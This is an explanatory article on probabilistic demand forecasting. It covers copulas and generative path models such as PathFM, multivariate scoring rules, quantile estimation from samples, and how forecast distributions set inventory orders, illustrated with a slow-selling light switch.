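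But the past periods may have little in common with the present one. *Uncertainty Quantification in Complex Simulation Models Using Ensemble Copula Coupling* (2013) therefore copies the order from a weather model's set of current forecasts. This should help when the dependence changes with the weather, but it carries over any errors in the model's dependence. *Generative machine learning methods for multivariate ensemble post-processing* (2022) notes that comparisons have often found the two methods about equally good.

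### Turning noise into a path

Generative models learn the joint distribution directly. A recent example is PathFM, from Yao and colleagues at Amazon and the California Institute of Technology. It uses flow matching, in which a network learns to turn a random starting point into a plausible future, step by step.

For each training example, the developers take a real future Y and random noise Z of the same length. They pick a time t between 0 and 1 and compute X_t = (1 − t)Z + tY, a point on the straight line between Z and Y. The network receives X_t, t and the history, and learns to predict Y − Z, the direction from Z to Y, by minimising squared error. For example, if three days of sales were (0, 0, 3) and the noise was (0.3, −1.1, 0.7), the point at t = 0.5 is (0.15, −0.55, 1.85) and the correct prediction is (−0.3, 1.1, 2.3).

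To forecast, the user draws new noise and follows the predicted directions from t = 0 to t = 1. Each new draw of noise gives another path. The network predicts all the days together, so it can learn that high days cluster without anyone specifying a copula.

Although the network is trained on squared error, it doesn't produce a smooth average path, as many weather models trained that way do. It would if it went from noise to forecast in one step. At t = 0 the point is pure noise and holds no information about the future, so the best prediction of Y − Z is the mean future minus Z. Adding that to Z gives the mean future, whatever the noise was. The paths differ from one another only because the network corrects its direction along the way, as the partly formed path comes to resemble one future more than the others.

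Those corrections take time, since each one requires another run of the network. Yao and colleagues started with a model that took ten steps, then trained a copy to reproduce its movements in a single run, a process called distillation. The copy predicts 20 small movements at once, and training compares them with the original's. It scored slightly better than the original on both marginal and path accuracy. Its speed also made it practical to train on the CRPS of finished forecasts, which improved the scores a little more.

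### Scores for whole paths

The energy score extends the CRPS from single values to paths. Write X and X′ for two independent paths drawn from the forecast, y for the actual path, and ‖·‖ for the ordinary straight-line distance between two paths, treated as points with one coordinate per day. Then

ES = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖.

For a single day, the energy score reduces to the CRPS. According to *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022), it is strictly proper as long as average distances are finite, but several studies have found that it reacts much more to errors in the distributions for individual days than to errors in the dependence between days.

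The meteorologists Michael Scheuerer and Thomas Hamill introduced the variogram score in 2015 to focus on dependence. It looks at the gap between each pair of days:

VS = Σ (|yᵢ − yⱼ|^p − E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|^p)², summed over pairs of days i and j.

Testers can weight the pairs, and usually set the exponent p to 0.5. *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (2021) explains that this choice makes the score most sensitive to small gaps. The variogram score is proper but not strictly proper, because adding 50 units to every day of every path would leave all the gaps, and therefore the score, unchanged. Testers therefore also need a score that checks the level.

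The normal example shows how differently the scores behave. Suppose the days really are independent, and one forecaster assumes so while another assumes that they all move together:

| Assumption | 0.95 quantile of the week | Expected CRPS per day | Expected energy score | Expected variogram score per pair of days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (true) | 787 | 11.3 | 36.1 | 3.4 |
| All move together | 930 | 11.3 | 39.9 | 22.6 |

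The CRPS can't detect the error. The energy score gets about 10% worse, and the variogram score is more than six times as high.

This doesn't prove that the energy score is bad at separating good forecasts from bad ones. *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (2019) argues that the percentage change in a score is the wrong measure of this ability. A small difference can be reliable if the score varies little from one test to the next. But small percentage changes are hard to interpret, so it's worth also scoring the quantity that matters to the user, for example by computing the CRPS of the weekly total.

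### Does a simple copula work?

Baron and colleagues tested their method on the foundation models TimesFM, Chronos-Bolt and TiRex. For each series in four well-known collections of business, economic and tourism data, they drew ten paths by autoregressive sampling and ten with the copula. The copula paths had similar or better variogram scores and often a better CRPS, especially at long horizons, because they avoided the errors that accumulate in autoregressive sampling. On the daily series of the M4 competition, with a 14-day horizon, the copula was 3.7 times as fast as autoregressive sampling for Chronos-Bolt, 72 times for TiRex and 100 times for TimesFM.

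The result is weaker evidence against autoregressive sampling than it looks, because all three models were built to forecast many steps at once and Baron and colleagues ran them one step at a time. A model designed for step-by-step sampling might do better.

Comparisons of this kind also mix two effects, since different methods can change the daily distributions as well as the dependence. Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths*, separated the two. They took forecasts from Chronos-2, TimesFM-3 and TiRex-2 on 14 tasks, each with several related series, and gave every method exactly the same set of values for each series and step. The methods could only rearrange those values into paths. The improvements over independent arrangement, with 100 paths, were:

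| Dependence added | Energy score | Variogram score across time | Variogram score across series | CRPS of the overall maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between steps | 2.7% | 21.6% | 0.0% | 24.6% |
| Between series | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Both | 2.5% | 21.6% | 4.7% | 26.1% |
| Schaake shuffle | 1.8% | 20.1% | 3.9% | 21.3% |

Copulas that linked the time steps showed the gain across time on all 14 datasets. Linking the series helped less reliably, and it worsened the variogram score across series on three datasets. On daily air quality data, adding both kinds of dependence nearly doubled the CRPS of the overall average, so past correlations between series can evidently mislead.

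Choi and colleagues found that setting ρ = 0.9 for every series worked about as well as estimating it from history. The fixed value improved the variogram score across time by 20.3% and the estimate improved it by 21.5%, and the interval for the difference includes zero. The choice of fixed value still mattered, because ρ = 0.5 improved the score by only 7.3% and ρ = 0.99 by 14.6%. Most of these series are strongly persistent, but a slow-selling item like the light switch may not be, so 0.9 may not suit it.

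They also scored the median line as if it were a path. With ten paths per forecast, its average energy score was 12.2, compared with 8.9 for independent paths and 8.8 for paths with dependence between steps. Nearly all of that improvement came from using a distribution, and very little from modelling the dependence. Dependence accounted for a larger share of the improvement in the variogram score across time, which was 305 for the median, 218 for independent paths and 199 for dependent ones.

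### PathFM against a quantile model with a copula

Yao and colleagues built fps-bench, a benchmark for forecast paths, from 94 of the 100 tasks in fev-bench. Three of its six scores apply to the path itself: the energy score, an energy score on the changes from step to step, and the variogram score. The other three are the CRPS of the total, of the maximum, and of the time at which the series first exceeds its recent peak. For each task and score, they divide the model's loss by that of the seasonal naive forecast. The final score is one minus the geometric mean of all 564 ratios, so higher is better.

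Quantile models can take part only if someone completes their forecasts. The researchers tried eight kinds of completion, each with two treatments of the tails, and used whichever scored highest. For TimesFM-3 the completion made a large difference:

| Forecast | Score on fps-bench |
|---|---|
| TimesFM-3, all steps share one rank | 0.4741 |
| TimesFM-3, independent steps | 0.4918 |
| TimesFM-3, dependence copied from blocks of history | 0.5257 |
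| TimesFM-3, chain of two-step copulas (D-vine) | 0.5358 |
| TimesFM-3, Baron and colleagues' copula | 0.5446 |
| PathFM, 300 million parameters | 0.5458 |

PathFM's lead over the best completion is not statistically significant, since the 95% interval for the difference, −0.010 to 0.013, includes zero. Using Baron and colleagues' copula instead of assuming independence improved TimesFM-3 by more than 40 times PathFM's lead. The most elaborate completions did worse than the simple one-parameter completion.

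The averages hide some differences between the tasks:

| Score | PathFM | TimesFM-3 with the copula |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.4995 | 0.5061 |
| Energy of changes | 0.4595 | 0.4574 |
| Variogram | 0.6305 | 0.6171 |
| Total | 0.5476 | 0.5586 |
| Maximum | 0.5234 | 0.4860 |
| Time of first crossing | 0.5924 | 0.6171 |

PathFM was clearly ahead on peaks, which matter for decisions such as planning electricity capacity. TimesFM-3 was slightly ahead on the time of the first crossing and on totals, which matter for weekly stock orders. The same team built PathFM and the benchmark, but it gave the rival models the completion that scored best on the test itself, which if anything favoured them.

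PathFM learned some dependence that the copula misses. When the researchers kept all of PathFM's values and changed only how they were arranged into paths, independent arrangement scored 0.4668, the copula 0.5321 and PathFM's own paths 0.5524. The copula therefore recovered about three-quarters of the gain from dependence. TimesFM-3's better daily distributions made up for the remaining quarter.

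Training directly on path quantities didn't widen the gap. Adding the energy score to PathFM's training loss had no measurable effect, and adding the CRPS of the path mean and maximum made the benchmark score slightly worse.

### The cost of sampling

Generating paths is no longer much slower than forecasting quantiles. Yao and colleagues timed forecasts of 288 steps on an Nvidia L4, a modest data-centre chip. The 126-million-parameter PathFM generated 32 paths in 52 milliseconds, and the 300-million-parameter version took roughly twice as long. Chronos-2 with independent completion took 23 milliseconds, TimesFM-3 took 161, and Sundial, an earlier flow-matching model, took 70. PathFM is fast partly because it processes the history once and reuses the result for every path.

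Choosing the starting noise more evenly also reduces the number of paths needed. With ordinary random draws, 32 paths may by chance include too many high values for Tuesday. In stratified sampling, the forecaster divides the normal distribution into 32 equally likely slices and takes the midpoint of each, using each midpoint once per day. The forecaster assigns the slices to paths at random, separately for each day, so the slices themselves don't link the days. On fev-bench, 32 stratified paths were almost as accurate as 256 ordinary ones.

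With 32 ordinary paths, the ranking on fps-bench reversed, and TimesFM-3 led PathFM by 0.5373 to 0.5341. With 2,000 ordinary paths, PathFM led by 0.5543 to 0.5486. None of these differences was significant either.

### When a learned joint model is worth having

For most forecasters who need paths and have a long history, a good quantile model with a simple copula is the best-supported choice. It takes little compute, it keeps the best available daily distributions, and no learned model has clearly beaten it on average. The case for a learned joint model is stronger when the history is short, when peaks matter, or when the forecast has to keep running for a long time.

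When Yao and colleagues cut the history to 64 steps, PathFM scored 0.434 and TimesFM-3 with the copula scored 0.403, a significant difference. With the full history of up to 8,192 steps, PathFM's lead was 0.007 and not significant. One reason for the wider gap with the short history is that 64 observations give only a rough estimate of the copula's ρ. A fixed value such as 0.9 might have narrowed the gap, but the researchers didn't test that.

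Short histories can also cause trouble because they leave the type of product uncertain. Suppose the shop has just started selling the light switch and can't tell whether it is the quiet product or the busy one. Sales on different days are independent once the type is known, but until then a high Monday makes the busy type more likely and so raises the forecast for every other day of the week. The correlation between any two days is 0.15, however far apart they are, and the standard deviation of the week's total is 8.9 instead of the 6.5 that independence would give. A copula fitted to the product's own history would miss this correlation, because it doesn't exist within a single quiet or busy product. A model trained on many products could learn it. It is unknown whether PathFM's advantage on short histories comes from this effect.

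Long simulations are the clearest case for learned paths. Yao and colleagues trained versions of PathFM on chaotic systems, which can't be predicted exactly for long, and ran them for 4,096 steps on 135 such systems. On four measures of how well the simulated paths matched real ones, such as in the range of states visited and the mix of frequencies, PathFM's errors were 49% to 69% lower than those of PANDA, a model specialised in chaotic systems. PANDA and Chronos-2 were at a disadvantage because the researchers fed each model's point forecasts back into it, and a path built from averages soon loses its variability. The first Chronos, which also draws samples, was a fairer comparison, and a two-step version of PathFM beat it by 23% to 60%. PathFM's errors were still several times higher than those between two stretches of real data.

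## How are sampled forecasts summarised into quantiles, and what is lost?

People who use a forecast usually want a few numbers, such as the 0.9 quantile, rather than a thousand sample paths. To estimate the quantile at level q from M sampled values for one day, the forecaster sorts the values from lowest to highest and takes the one in position qM, rounding up if this isn't a whole number. Suppose a model draws ten values for tomorrow's light switch sales: 0, 3, 0, 1, 0, 5, 2, 0, 1 and 0. In order they are 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 5, so the estimated 0.9 quantile is the ninth value, 3.

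The same method works for a quantity that depends on several days, but the forecaster has to calculate the quantity on each path before sorting. Here are five paths for three days:

| Path | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Total | Highest day | First day with 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Wednesday |
| B | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 | 10 | Wednesday |
| C | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | None |
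| D | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 5 | Monday |
| E | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | Tuesday |
| Median | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | Wednesday |

Across the five paths, the median total is 4, the median highest day is 3, and sales reach 3 on four paths. Using only the daily medians, 0, 1 and 1, would give a total of 2, a highest day of 1, and no sales as high as 3. Adding high daily quantiles usually overestimates the total instead, as in the seven-day example.

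Sorting the sampled values for each day separately loses the relationship between values on different days. Perez-Diaz and colleagues note that a forecaster who later needs a total over several days, or the time when the series crosses a threshold, must generate the paths again, which may be impossible without the original model. Nixtla, which makes the TimeGPT forecasting model, offers simulated paths alongside quantiles for such questions.

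### How many draws are enough?

The true 0.9 quantile of light switch sales is 5, so the estimate of 3 was too low. Estimates this low are common with ten draws, which give 3 or less 54% of the time. With 100 draws, the chance falls to 10%.

For a continuous quantity, the typical error of the estimate is about

√(q(1 − q)/M) ÷ p(y),

where y is the true quantile and p(y) is the probability density there. The square root is the typical error in the share of draws that fall below y. Dividing by the density turns this into an error in units. In the tails the density is low and the draws are far apart, so a small error in probability moves the estimate a long way.

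Estimating a quantile of a standard normal distribution from 100 draws gives a typical error of about 0.17 standard deviations at the 0.9 quantile and 0.37 at the 0.99 quantile. A thousand draws reduce these errors to 0.05 and 0.12. If daily demand for a product is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 units, the 0.99 quantile estimated from 100 draws is typically off by about 7 units. Halving the error takes four times as many draws. *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Estimation of Quantiles* (Doss, 2012) notes that researchers almost always report simulated quantiles without any measure of this error.

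A hundred draws per forecast is a common choice. *Quantile-Guided Diffusion for Probabilistic Time-Series Forecasting* (2026) uses 100 for its final tests, but only 16 or 4 for checks during training. *A Decomposable Forward Process in Diffusion Models for Time-Series Forecasting* (2026) also uses 100, and reduces them to 19 quantiles before scoring. *VAEneu* (2024) uses 1,000. Yao and colleagues use only 32 paths for fps-bench, though they spread the starting noise evenly to make each path more informative. A sample of 32 ordinary draws has a 19% chance of containing no ten-unit day.

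A small number of draws can look sufficient when judged by average scores. In *Koopman Generative Operators for Efficient Probabilistic Time-Series Forecasting* (2026), the CRPS with 20 draws was within 0.005 of its value with 100, averaged over four datasets. But errors in the tails barely change the CRPS, so 20 draws may still be far too few to estimate a 0.99 quantile.

Too few draws also make intervals too narrow, even if the model is perfect. Sorting 32 draws from the true distribution leaves 33 gaps, including those below the lowest draw and above the highest, and the outcome is equally likely to land in any of them. The 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles are the 4th and 29th draws, which have 25 gaps between them, so the "80%" interval contains the outcome only 25/33, or 76%, of the time. With 1,024 draws, this rises to 79.9%.

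Yao and colleagues found that PathFM's coverage rose by 4 percentage points between these two sample sizes, about as much as calculated. More draws won't close the rest of the gap, which is mostly due to the model's own overconfidence. With 512 draws, a perfect model's 90% intervals would contain 89.9% of outcomes, but those of the larger PathFM contained 86.5%.

For whole-number demand, estimates of some quantiles stay uncertain however many draws the forecaster takes. The light switch's 0.95 quantile is 5, because the chance of selling 5 or fewer is exactly 0.95. If more than 5% of the draws are ten-unit days, the estimate is 10 instead of 5. This happens 38% of the time with 100 draws and 46% of the time with 1,000.

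### What a short list of levels leaves out

Models that output quantiles directly have no sampling error, but they give only the levels their developers chose. *IND-Eval* (2026), the benchmark of industrial tasks, scores nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9, which can't provide a 90% interval. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026), a comparison of carbon-intensity forecasts for Nordic electricity, uses 21 levels, enough to check both 80% and 90% intervals.

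The best levels depend on the product. *fable.intermittent* (2026), which compares methods for slow sellers, scores the levels 0.5, 0.75, 0.835, 0.975 and 0.995. It leaves out low levels because most of those quantiles are zero. The light switch's quantiles at these five levels are 1, 2, 3, 10 and 10, so they include the ten-unit day that the usual nine levels miss.

Forecasters usually estimate a quantile between two known levels by drawing a straight line between their values. The light switch's 0.8 quantile is 3 and its 0.9 quantile is 5, so the line gives 4 at level 0.85. The true 0.85 quantile is 3, and the product never sells exactly 4. The error is small here, but Yao and colleagues warn that a few quantiles can describe a distribution with several peaks quite badly.

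The forecaster has to guess the shape of the distribution beyond the last quantile level. Suppose a product's daily demand is normal with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. A Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails, can have the same 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles and differ by less than two units at the seven levels between them. But its 0.99 quantile is 171, while the normal distribution's is 147.

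The guess about the tails can matter more than the choice of model. Yao and colleagues compared two ways to extend TimesFM-3's quantiles, one that holds the outermost value fixed and one that lets the probability fall off exponentially. With evenly spread draws, the exponential tails improved the path score for four of the eight ways of linking the steps and worsened it for the other four. With the best of the eight, the exponential tails raised the score from 0.5336 to 0.5446, an increase about nine times as large as PathFM's lead over TimesFM-3. For extreme quantiles, Perez-Diaz and colleagues recommend retraining the model on those levels.

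When predicted quantiles cross, the standard repair is to sort them. If a model forecasts 4 units at level 0.8 and 3 units at level 0.9, sorting assigns 3 to level 0.8 and 4 to level 0.9. *Quantile and Probability Curves Without Crossing* (Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon, 2007) proved that the sorted curve is closer to the true one than the original. Sorting also reduces the total pinball loss whenever it changes anything, according to *An Efficient Multi Quantile Regression Network* (2024). In this example the loss falls by 0.1, whatever the actual sales.

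Sorting quantile forecasts that cross can spoil calibration at individual levels. *Calibrated Multi-Level Quantile Forecasting* (2025) constructs a sequence in which forecasts at levels 0.5 and 0.75 have the right long-run coverage but sometimes cross. After sorting, their coverage is 3/8 and 7/8. The practical risk is small if crossings are rare, which is why *TabICLv2* (2026), a model for tabular data, sorts by default. The network in *Forecasting Multivariate Time Series under Predictive Heterogeneity* (2026) doesn't need sorting, because it predicts the lowest quantile and then adds non-negative amounts to get the higher ones.

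The mean is also hard to recover from a few quantiles. It equals the area under the quantile curve from level 0 to level 1, so a forecaster can estimate it by joining the quantiles with straight lines and holding the outermost values fixed beyond them. For the light switch's nine quantiles, this gives 1.45, which is closer to the mean of 1.8 than the 1.33 from simply averaging them. Of the remaining shortfall of 0.35, 0.25 comes from the missing ten-unit day and 0.10 from the straight lines.

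### Fan charts and bands for whole paths

Forecasters often plot quantiles as a fan chart, with a central line and shaded bands that usually widen into the future. Each band is made of separate intervals, one for each time step, so a 90% band usually has less than a 90% chance of containing the whole path. If 24 steps are independent and each has a 90% interval, the chance that the actual path stays inside all of them is 0.9^24, or about 8%.

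The same mistake is possible with any curve made of separate estimates. *Calibrated Horizon-Weighted Local Projection Designs for Markov Switchbacks* (2026) estimates how an effect changes over eight steps. In its simulations, separate 95% intervals for each step contained the entire curve in about 62% to 69% of cases, while bands designed for the entire curve contained it in about 94% to 95%.

The seven-day band used each path's largest deviation from the daily mean. When some steps are more uncertain than others, Perez-Diaz and colleagues first divide each deviation by that step's spread, such as its standard deviation, so that the most uncertain steps don't set the width everywhere. For a 90% band, the multiplier c is the 0.9 quantile of the paths' largest scaled deviations, and the band at each step extends c spreads either side of the centre. For 24 independent days of normally distributed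 demand with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, c is about 2.85 and the band runs from 43 to 157, while the separate 90% intervals run from 67 to 133. If the days move together perfectly, c is 1.64 and the band matches the separate intervals.

A forecaster without sample paths can again widen the separate intervals, this time by dividing the 10% chance of a miss equally among the 24 steps (the Bonferroni correction). This gives a c of about 2.87 however the steps depend on each other, which is nearly exact if they are independent and 74% too wide if they move together. *Model-free Bootstrap Prediction Regions for Multivariate Time Series* (2021) describes the correction as too cautious for correlated steps and mentions bands that tolerate a few misses. If the path may leave the band at one of the 24 steps, c falls to about 2.3 for independent steps.

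A band built from sample paths is only as reliable as the model that generated them. Perez-Diaz and colleagues suggest correcting for this with conformal prediction on whole paths, which sets c from the largest scaled errors of past forecasts. *The Simulacrum* (2026) proposes training a network to output the band directly, using the largest pinball loss at any step as the loss.

### Adding up across stores and regions

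Store quantiles don't add up to the regional quantile, for the same reason that daily quantiles don't add up to the weekly one. Hu and Kang show this for two stores with independent demand averaging 40 and 60 units. The stores' 0.95 quantiles add up to 154.9, but the 0.95 quantile of total demand is 140.7, because the stores are rarely at their busiest on the same day.

The sum of the stores' quantiles isn't a safe upper limit either. Depending on how demand at the two stores is related, the 0.95 quantile of the total could be anywhere from 114.0 to 166.4. For slow sellers, the sum can be too low even if the stores are independent. Suppose two stores sell the light switch, each with a 0.95 quantile of 5. The quantiles sum to 10, but the 0.95 quantile of total sales is 11, since there is a 5.75% chance that one store sells ten and the other sells at least one.

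When there are many series, the sum of their quantiles can be very far from the quantile of their total. In Hu and Kang's forecasts of Australian tourism, adding up the 0.95 quantiles of 76 regions overstated the national 0.95 quantile by about 3.2 million overnight trips a quarter, typically 1.6 times the width of the national 90% interval.

Means add up within a single joint distribution, but mean forecasts from separate models usually don't. Suppose the stores' models forecast 40 and 60, and a regional model forecasts 85. The bottom-up method discards the regional forecast and reports 100. Another method adjusts all three forecasts, changing the least reliable ones most. If their errors are uncorrelated, with variances of 400, 100 and 500, the forecaster divides the gap of 15 in those proportions. The stores' forecasts fall by 6 and 1.5 to 34 and 58.5, and the region's rises by 7.5 to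 92.5, which is now the sum of the stores' forecasts. The widely used minimum trace method, or MinT, makes this kind of adjustment using the estimated variances and correlations of past errors.

To make whole distributions consistent, the forecaster applies the same adjustment to every joint sample, so that the stores add up to the region in each sample, before taking quantiles. The resulting quantiles still don't add up, and they shouldn't, because Hu and Kang show that, for continuous demand, the true quantiles add up at every level only if all the series rise and fall in lockstep. A company that requires quantiles to add up at every level will therefore misstate at least one of them, unless its stores do move in lockstep. Sorting each store's samples and matching them by rank before adding them makes the same assumption, perhaps without the forecaster noticing.

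Even means can be inconsistent when one forecast quantity is a ratio of others. Hu and Kang give an example with two equally likely futures, one with 10 unemployed people in a labour force of 100 and the other with 40 in a labour force of 200. The mean unemployment rate is 15%, but dividing the mean number of unemployed people by the mean labour force gives 16.7%.

Consistent forecasts are also not enough to decide how to share out stock. If the two stores have only 85 units between them, adjusting their means in proportion to variance gives them 28 and 57 units. This costs 58% more than the best allocation and is worse than taking 7.5 units from each store. The adjustment takes the most units from the store with the least certain demand, which is also where running out costs most.

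## How does a predictive distribution set an inventory order?

To turn a predictive distribution into an order, a shop needs to know the cost of running short and the cost of having stock left over. The simplest case is the newsvendor problem, in which the shop orders once, before it knows demand, and can't use the leftovers later.

### The newsvendor rule

Let c_u be the cost of each unit short and c_o the cost of each unit left over. Suppose the shop has settled on Q units and is considering one more. If demand turns out to be Q or less, which has probability F(Q), the extra unit is left over and costs c_o. If demand is higher, the extra unit sells and saves c_u. It is worth ordering on average as long as

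c_u(1 − F(Q)) > c_o F(Q), or equivalently F(Q) < c_u/(c_u + c_o).

F(Q) never falls as Q increases, so the shop should order the smallest Q for which F(Q) is at least c_u/(c_u + c_o). Inventory theorists call c_u/(c_u + c_o) the critical ratio, and this Q is the quantile at that level.

For the light switch, with a cost of 9 for each unit short and 1 for each left over, the critical ratio is 9/10 and the 0.9 quantile is 5:

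| Units ordered | Expected units left over | Expected units short | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (median) | 0.40 | 1.20 | 11.20 |
| 2 (rounded mean) | 1.00 | 0.80 | 8.20 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.55 | 6.70 |
| 5 (0.9 quantile) | 3.45 | 0.25 | 5.70 |
| 10 | 8.20 | 0 | 8.20 |

Ordering 5 leaves the shop with an average of 3.45 unsold units of a product that sells 1.8 a day, but this is worthwhile because a leftover unit costs less than a shortage. Ordering 10, enough for the busiest possible day, costs as much as ordering the rounded mean.

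The shop doesn't need to know its costs exactly. The cumulative probability of demand, F, jumps from 0.85 at 3 units to 0.95 at 5, so the best order is 5 units whenever being one unit short costs between about 6 and 19 times as much as having one left over.

In an example from *Choice under uncertainty*, a baker spends 10 cents on each bagel, sells it for $1.50 and gives away the unsold ones. Each unsold bagel loses 10 cents and each missed sale loses a $1.40 margin, so the critical ratio is about 93%. If demand is normal with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 80, the baker should make about 618. Making 500, the point forecast, would meet all demand on only half of days, and waste and lost margin would average about $48 a day, compared with about $16 for the best quantity.

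The cost of a shortage is usually the hardest number to estimate, because a disappointed customer may buy a substitute, come back tomorrow or never return. *Choice under uncertainty* cites a study of a mail-order business in which the indirect costs of a stockout, such as lost later purchases, were almost twice the revenue lost in the stockout. If the same were true of bagels, each missed sale would cost about $4.40, and the baker should make about 660.

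### Ordering again and again

Most shops reorder regularly and keep unsold light switches on the shelf, so a leftover unit costs a night's storage and tied-up cash rather than its full value. Many firms use an order-up-to policy. At each review, the shop calculates its stock position, which is the units on the shelf plus those on order minus any it owes to customers. It then orders enough to raise the position to a fixed level, S.

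Suppose the shop reviews its stock every evening and deliveries take two full days, so that Monday evening's order is on the shelf on Thursday morning. Everything on order on Monday evening arrives by then, and nothing ordered later arrives before Friday. Thursday's closing stock is therefore S minus the demand on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, and a negative result means the shop owes units to customers.

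These three days are the protection period, the lead time L plus the review interval R. If each unit on the shelf costs 1 a night and each unit owed costs 9, the shop faces the newsvendor problem again, with three days' demand in place of one day's. The best S is the 0.9 quantile of total demand over the three days.

Textbooks usually calculate S from the daily mean μ and standard deviation σ:

S = μ(L + R) + zσ√(L + R).

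The first term is expected demand over the protection period, and the second is the safety stock. If daily demands are independent, total demand over the period has a standard deviation of σ√(L + R). If the total is also normally distributed, its quantile at the target level is z standard deviations above the mean, where z is 1.28 for the 0.9 quantile.

For the light switch the formula gives 5.4 + 5.4 = 10.8, so the shop would order up to 11. The alternatives compare as follows, assuming that the days are independent:

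| Rule | Order-up-to level | Expected cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Three-day mean, rounded | 5 | 17.73 |
| Textbook formula, rounded up | 11 | 9.10 |
| 0.9 quantile of the three-day total | 12 | 9.07 |
| Sum of three daily 0.9 quantiles | 15 | 10.40 |

The textbook formula does almost as well as the exact quantile, even though the daily distribution is far from normal. This is because the sum of several independent days is closer to normal than a single day, and the cost changes little for orders near the optimum.

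The formula does much worse with a short protection period and a high target. Suppose the shop can restock overnight and a shortage costs 99 times as much as a leftover. The formula gives 7.5, so the shop would stock 8, at an expected cost of 16.20. Stocking the true 0.99 quantile, which is 10, would lower the expected cost to 8.20.

### When the formula's assumptions fail

The formula also assumes that the forecast is unbiased, that its errors are independent from day to day and equally variable, and that lead times are fixed. The light switch example meets these conditions by construction. *The inventory performance of forecasting methods* (Petropoulos, Wang and Disney, 2019) points out that the usual model also makes the simplifying assumptions that customers wait for out-of-stock items and that suppliers can always deliver the full order.

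Correlation between days can make the formula's safety stock much too small. For the fast seller, whose daily demand averages 100 with a standard deviation of 20, the formula gives a safety stock of 87 for a 7-day protection period and a 95% target. If neighbouring days have a correlation of 0.5, as in the earlier example, the shop needs 136. With 87, it would avoid a stockout about 85% of the time.

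Fernández-Palacios, Ceballos and Muñoz-Ocaña (2026), in *Safety stock calculation with heteroscedastic, autocorrelated and non-normal forecast errors*, checked how often these assumptions fail for 153 products from a consumer goods company, using four years of weekly forecasts. About half of the products had strong positive correlation between one week's error and the next. For 47%, the size of the errors depended on the size of the forecast. A statistical test rejected normal errors for 31%. The forecasts also tended to be too high.

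A simple way to allow for correlation is to measure errors in total demand over the whole period instead of scaling up the weekly errors. These errors should come from the forecasts that planners had when they placed the order. This company fixes its production plan four weeks ahead, so Fernández-Palacios and colleagues added up the errors in forecasts for weeks four to seven. Forecasts for next week would have smaller errors, and using those errors would lead to too little stock.

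They then fitted a distribution to each product's total errors and widened or narrowed it depending on the current forecast. In a simulation of 2025, which they had kept out of the fitting, their method cut average stock by 9.9% compared with the company's existing method. The share of demand filled did not fall significantly, though slightly more weeks had a stockout. The simulation left out 65 of the 218 products, for which the method gave no usable answer because they had too little history, badly over-optimistic forecasts or a calculated safety stock of more than a month's sales. Those 65 made up about 4% of production volume, but they include some of the products for which setting stock is hardest.

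For several of the fitted distribution families, including the lognormal, the stock needed to fill 98% of demand was also far larger than any error the company had ever seen. The researchers rejected those families because this stock level depended almost entirely on the assumed shape of the tail.

### Simulating lead-time demand

A shop with sample paths of demand can find its order-up-to level by simulation instead of using the formula. It draws a delivery time from the supplier's record, adds the review interval to get a protection period, and totals the demand on a sample path of that length. It repeats this several thousand times and sets the order-up-to level to the quantile of the totals at the critical ratio.

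This method doesn't assume that demand is normal or that the days are independent. It also handles uncertain delivery times, though how much that uncertainty matters varies greatly between products. If deliveries take one day or three with equal probability, instead of always two, the protection period is either two days or four.

For the light switch, the 0.9 quantile of total demand stays at 12, because demand is so erratic that the delivery time adds little. For the fast seller, the same change raises the 0.9 quantile from 344 to 434, because two extra days mean about 200 extra units. A shop that kept ordering up to 344 would avoid a stockout only 54% of the time.

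Some textbooks add a term for the variance of the delivery time to the normal formula. For the fast seller this gives 436 at the 0.9 level, which is almost exactly right, but 546 at the 0.99 level, where the true quantile is 482. No single bell curve can describe total demand, which clusters around 200 and 400. At the consumer goods company, variation in supply times accounted for less than 4% of the total variance, so Fernández-Palacios and colleagues left it out.

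If daily demands are independent, simulation isn't necessary. *Stochastic Predictive Analytics for Stocks in the Newsvendor Problem* (Pury, 2025) gives a step-by-step calculation of the probability of having each number of units left after each day, for any distribution of daily demand. For example, the probability of having two left tomorrow is the sum of the probabilities of reaching two from each of today's possible stock levels. With five light switches and no deliveries, the chance that the shelf is empty is 15% after one day, 32% after two and 50% after three. A manager can use these numbers to decide how urgent an order is.

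### Days without a stockout and demand filled

Many firms find shortage costs too hard to estimate and set a service target instead. There are two common measures, and they can give very different numbers. One is the chance of getting through a period without a stockout, often called the cycle service level. The other is the fill rate, the share of demanded units that the shop supplies from stock. For the light switch with overnight restocking:

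| Stock each morning | Chance of no stockout | Share of demand filled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 33% |
| 3 | 85% | 69% |
| 5 | 95% | 86% |
| 8 | 95% | 94% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

With five units in stock, the shop falls short of demand on only one day in twenty, but it fails to supply 14% of demand because the rare ten-unit days account for 28% of all units demanded. Stocking eight units instead of five doesn't prevent any stockouts, but it reduces the shortfall in each from five units to two.

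If the shop stocks the fast seller's mean demand of 100 units, by contrast, it runs out on half of all days but still fills 92% of demand, because most shortages are small.

The newsvendor quantile sets the chance of no stockout. To reach a target fill rate β, the shop chooses the stock level at which the expected shortage equals (1 − β) times expected demand. For the light switch, a 90% fill rate allows an average shortage of 0.18 units a day and requires 7 units in stock, while a 90% chance of no stockout requires only 5. Both calculations need the distribution, and the fill rate depends on how often demand exceeds the stock level and by how much.

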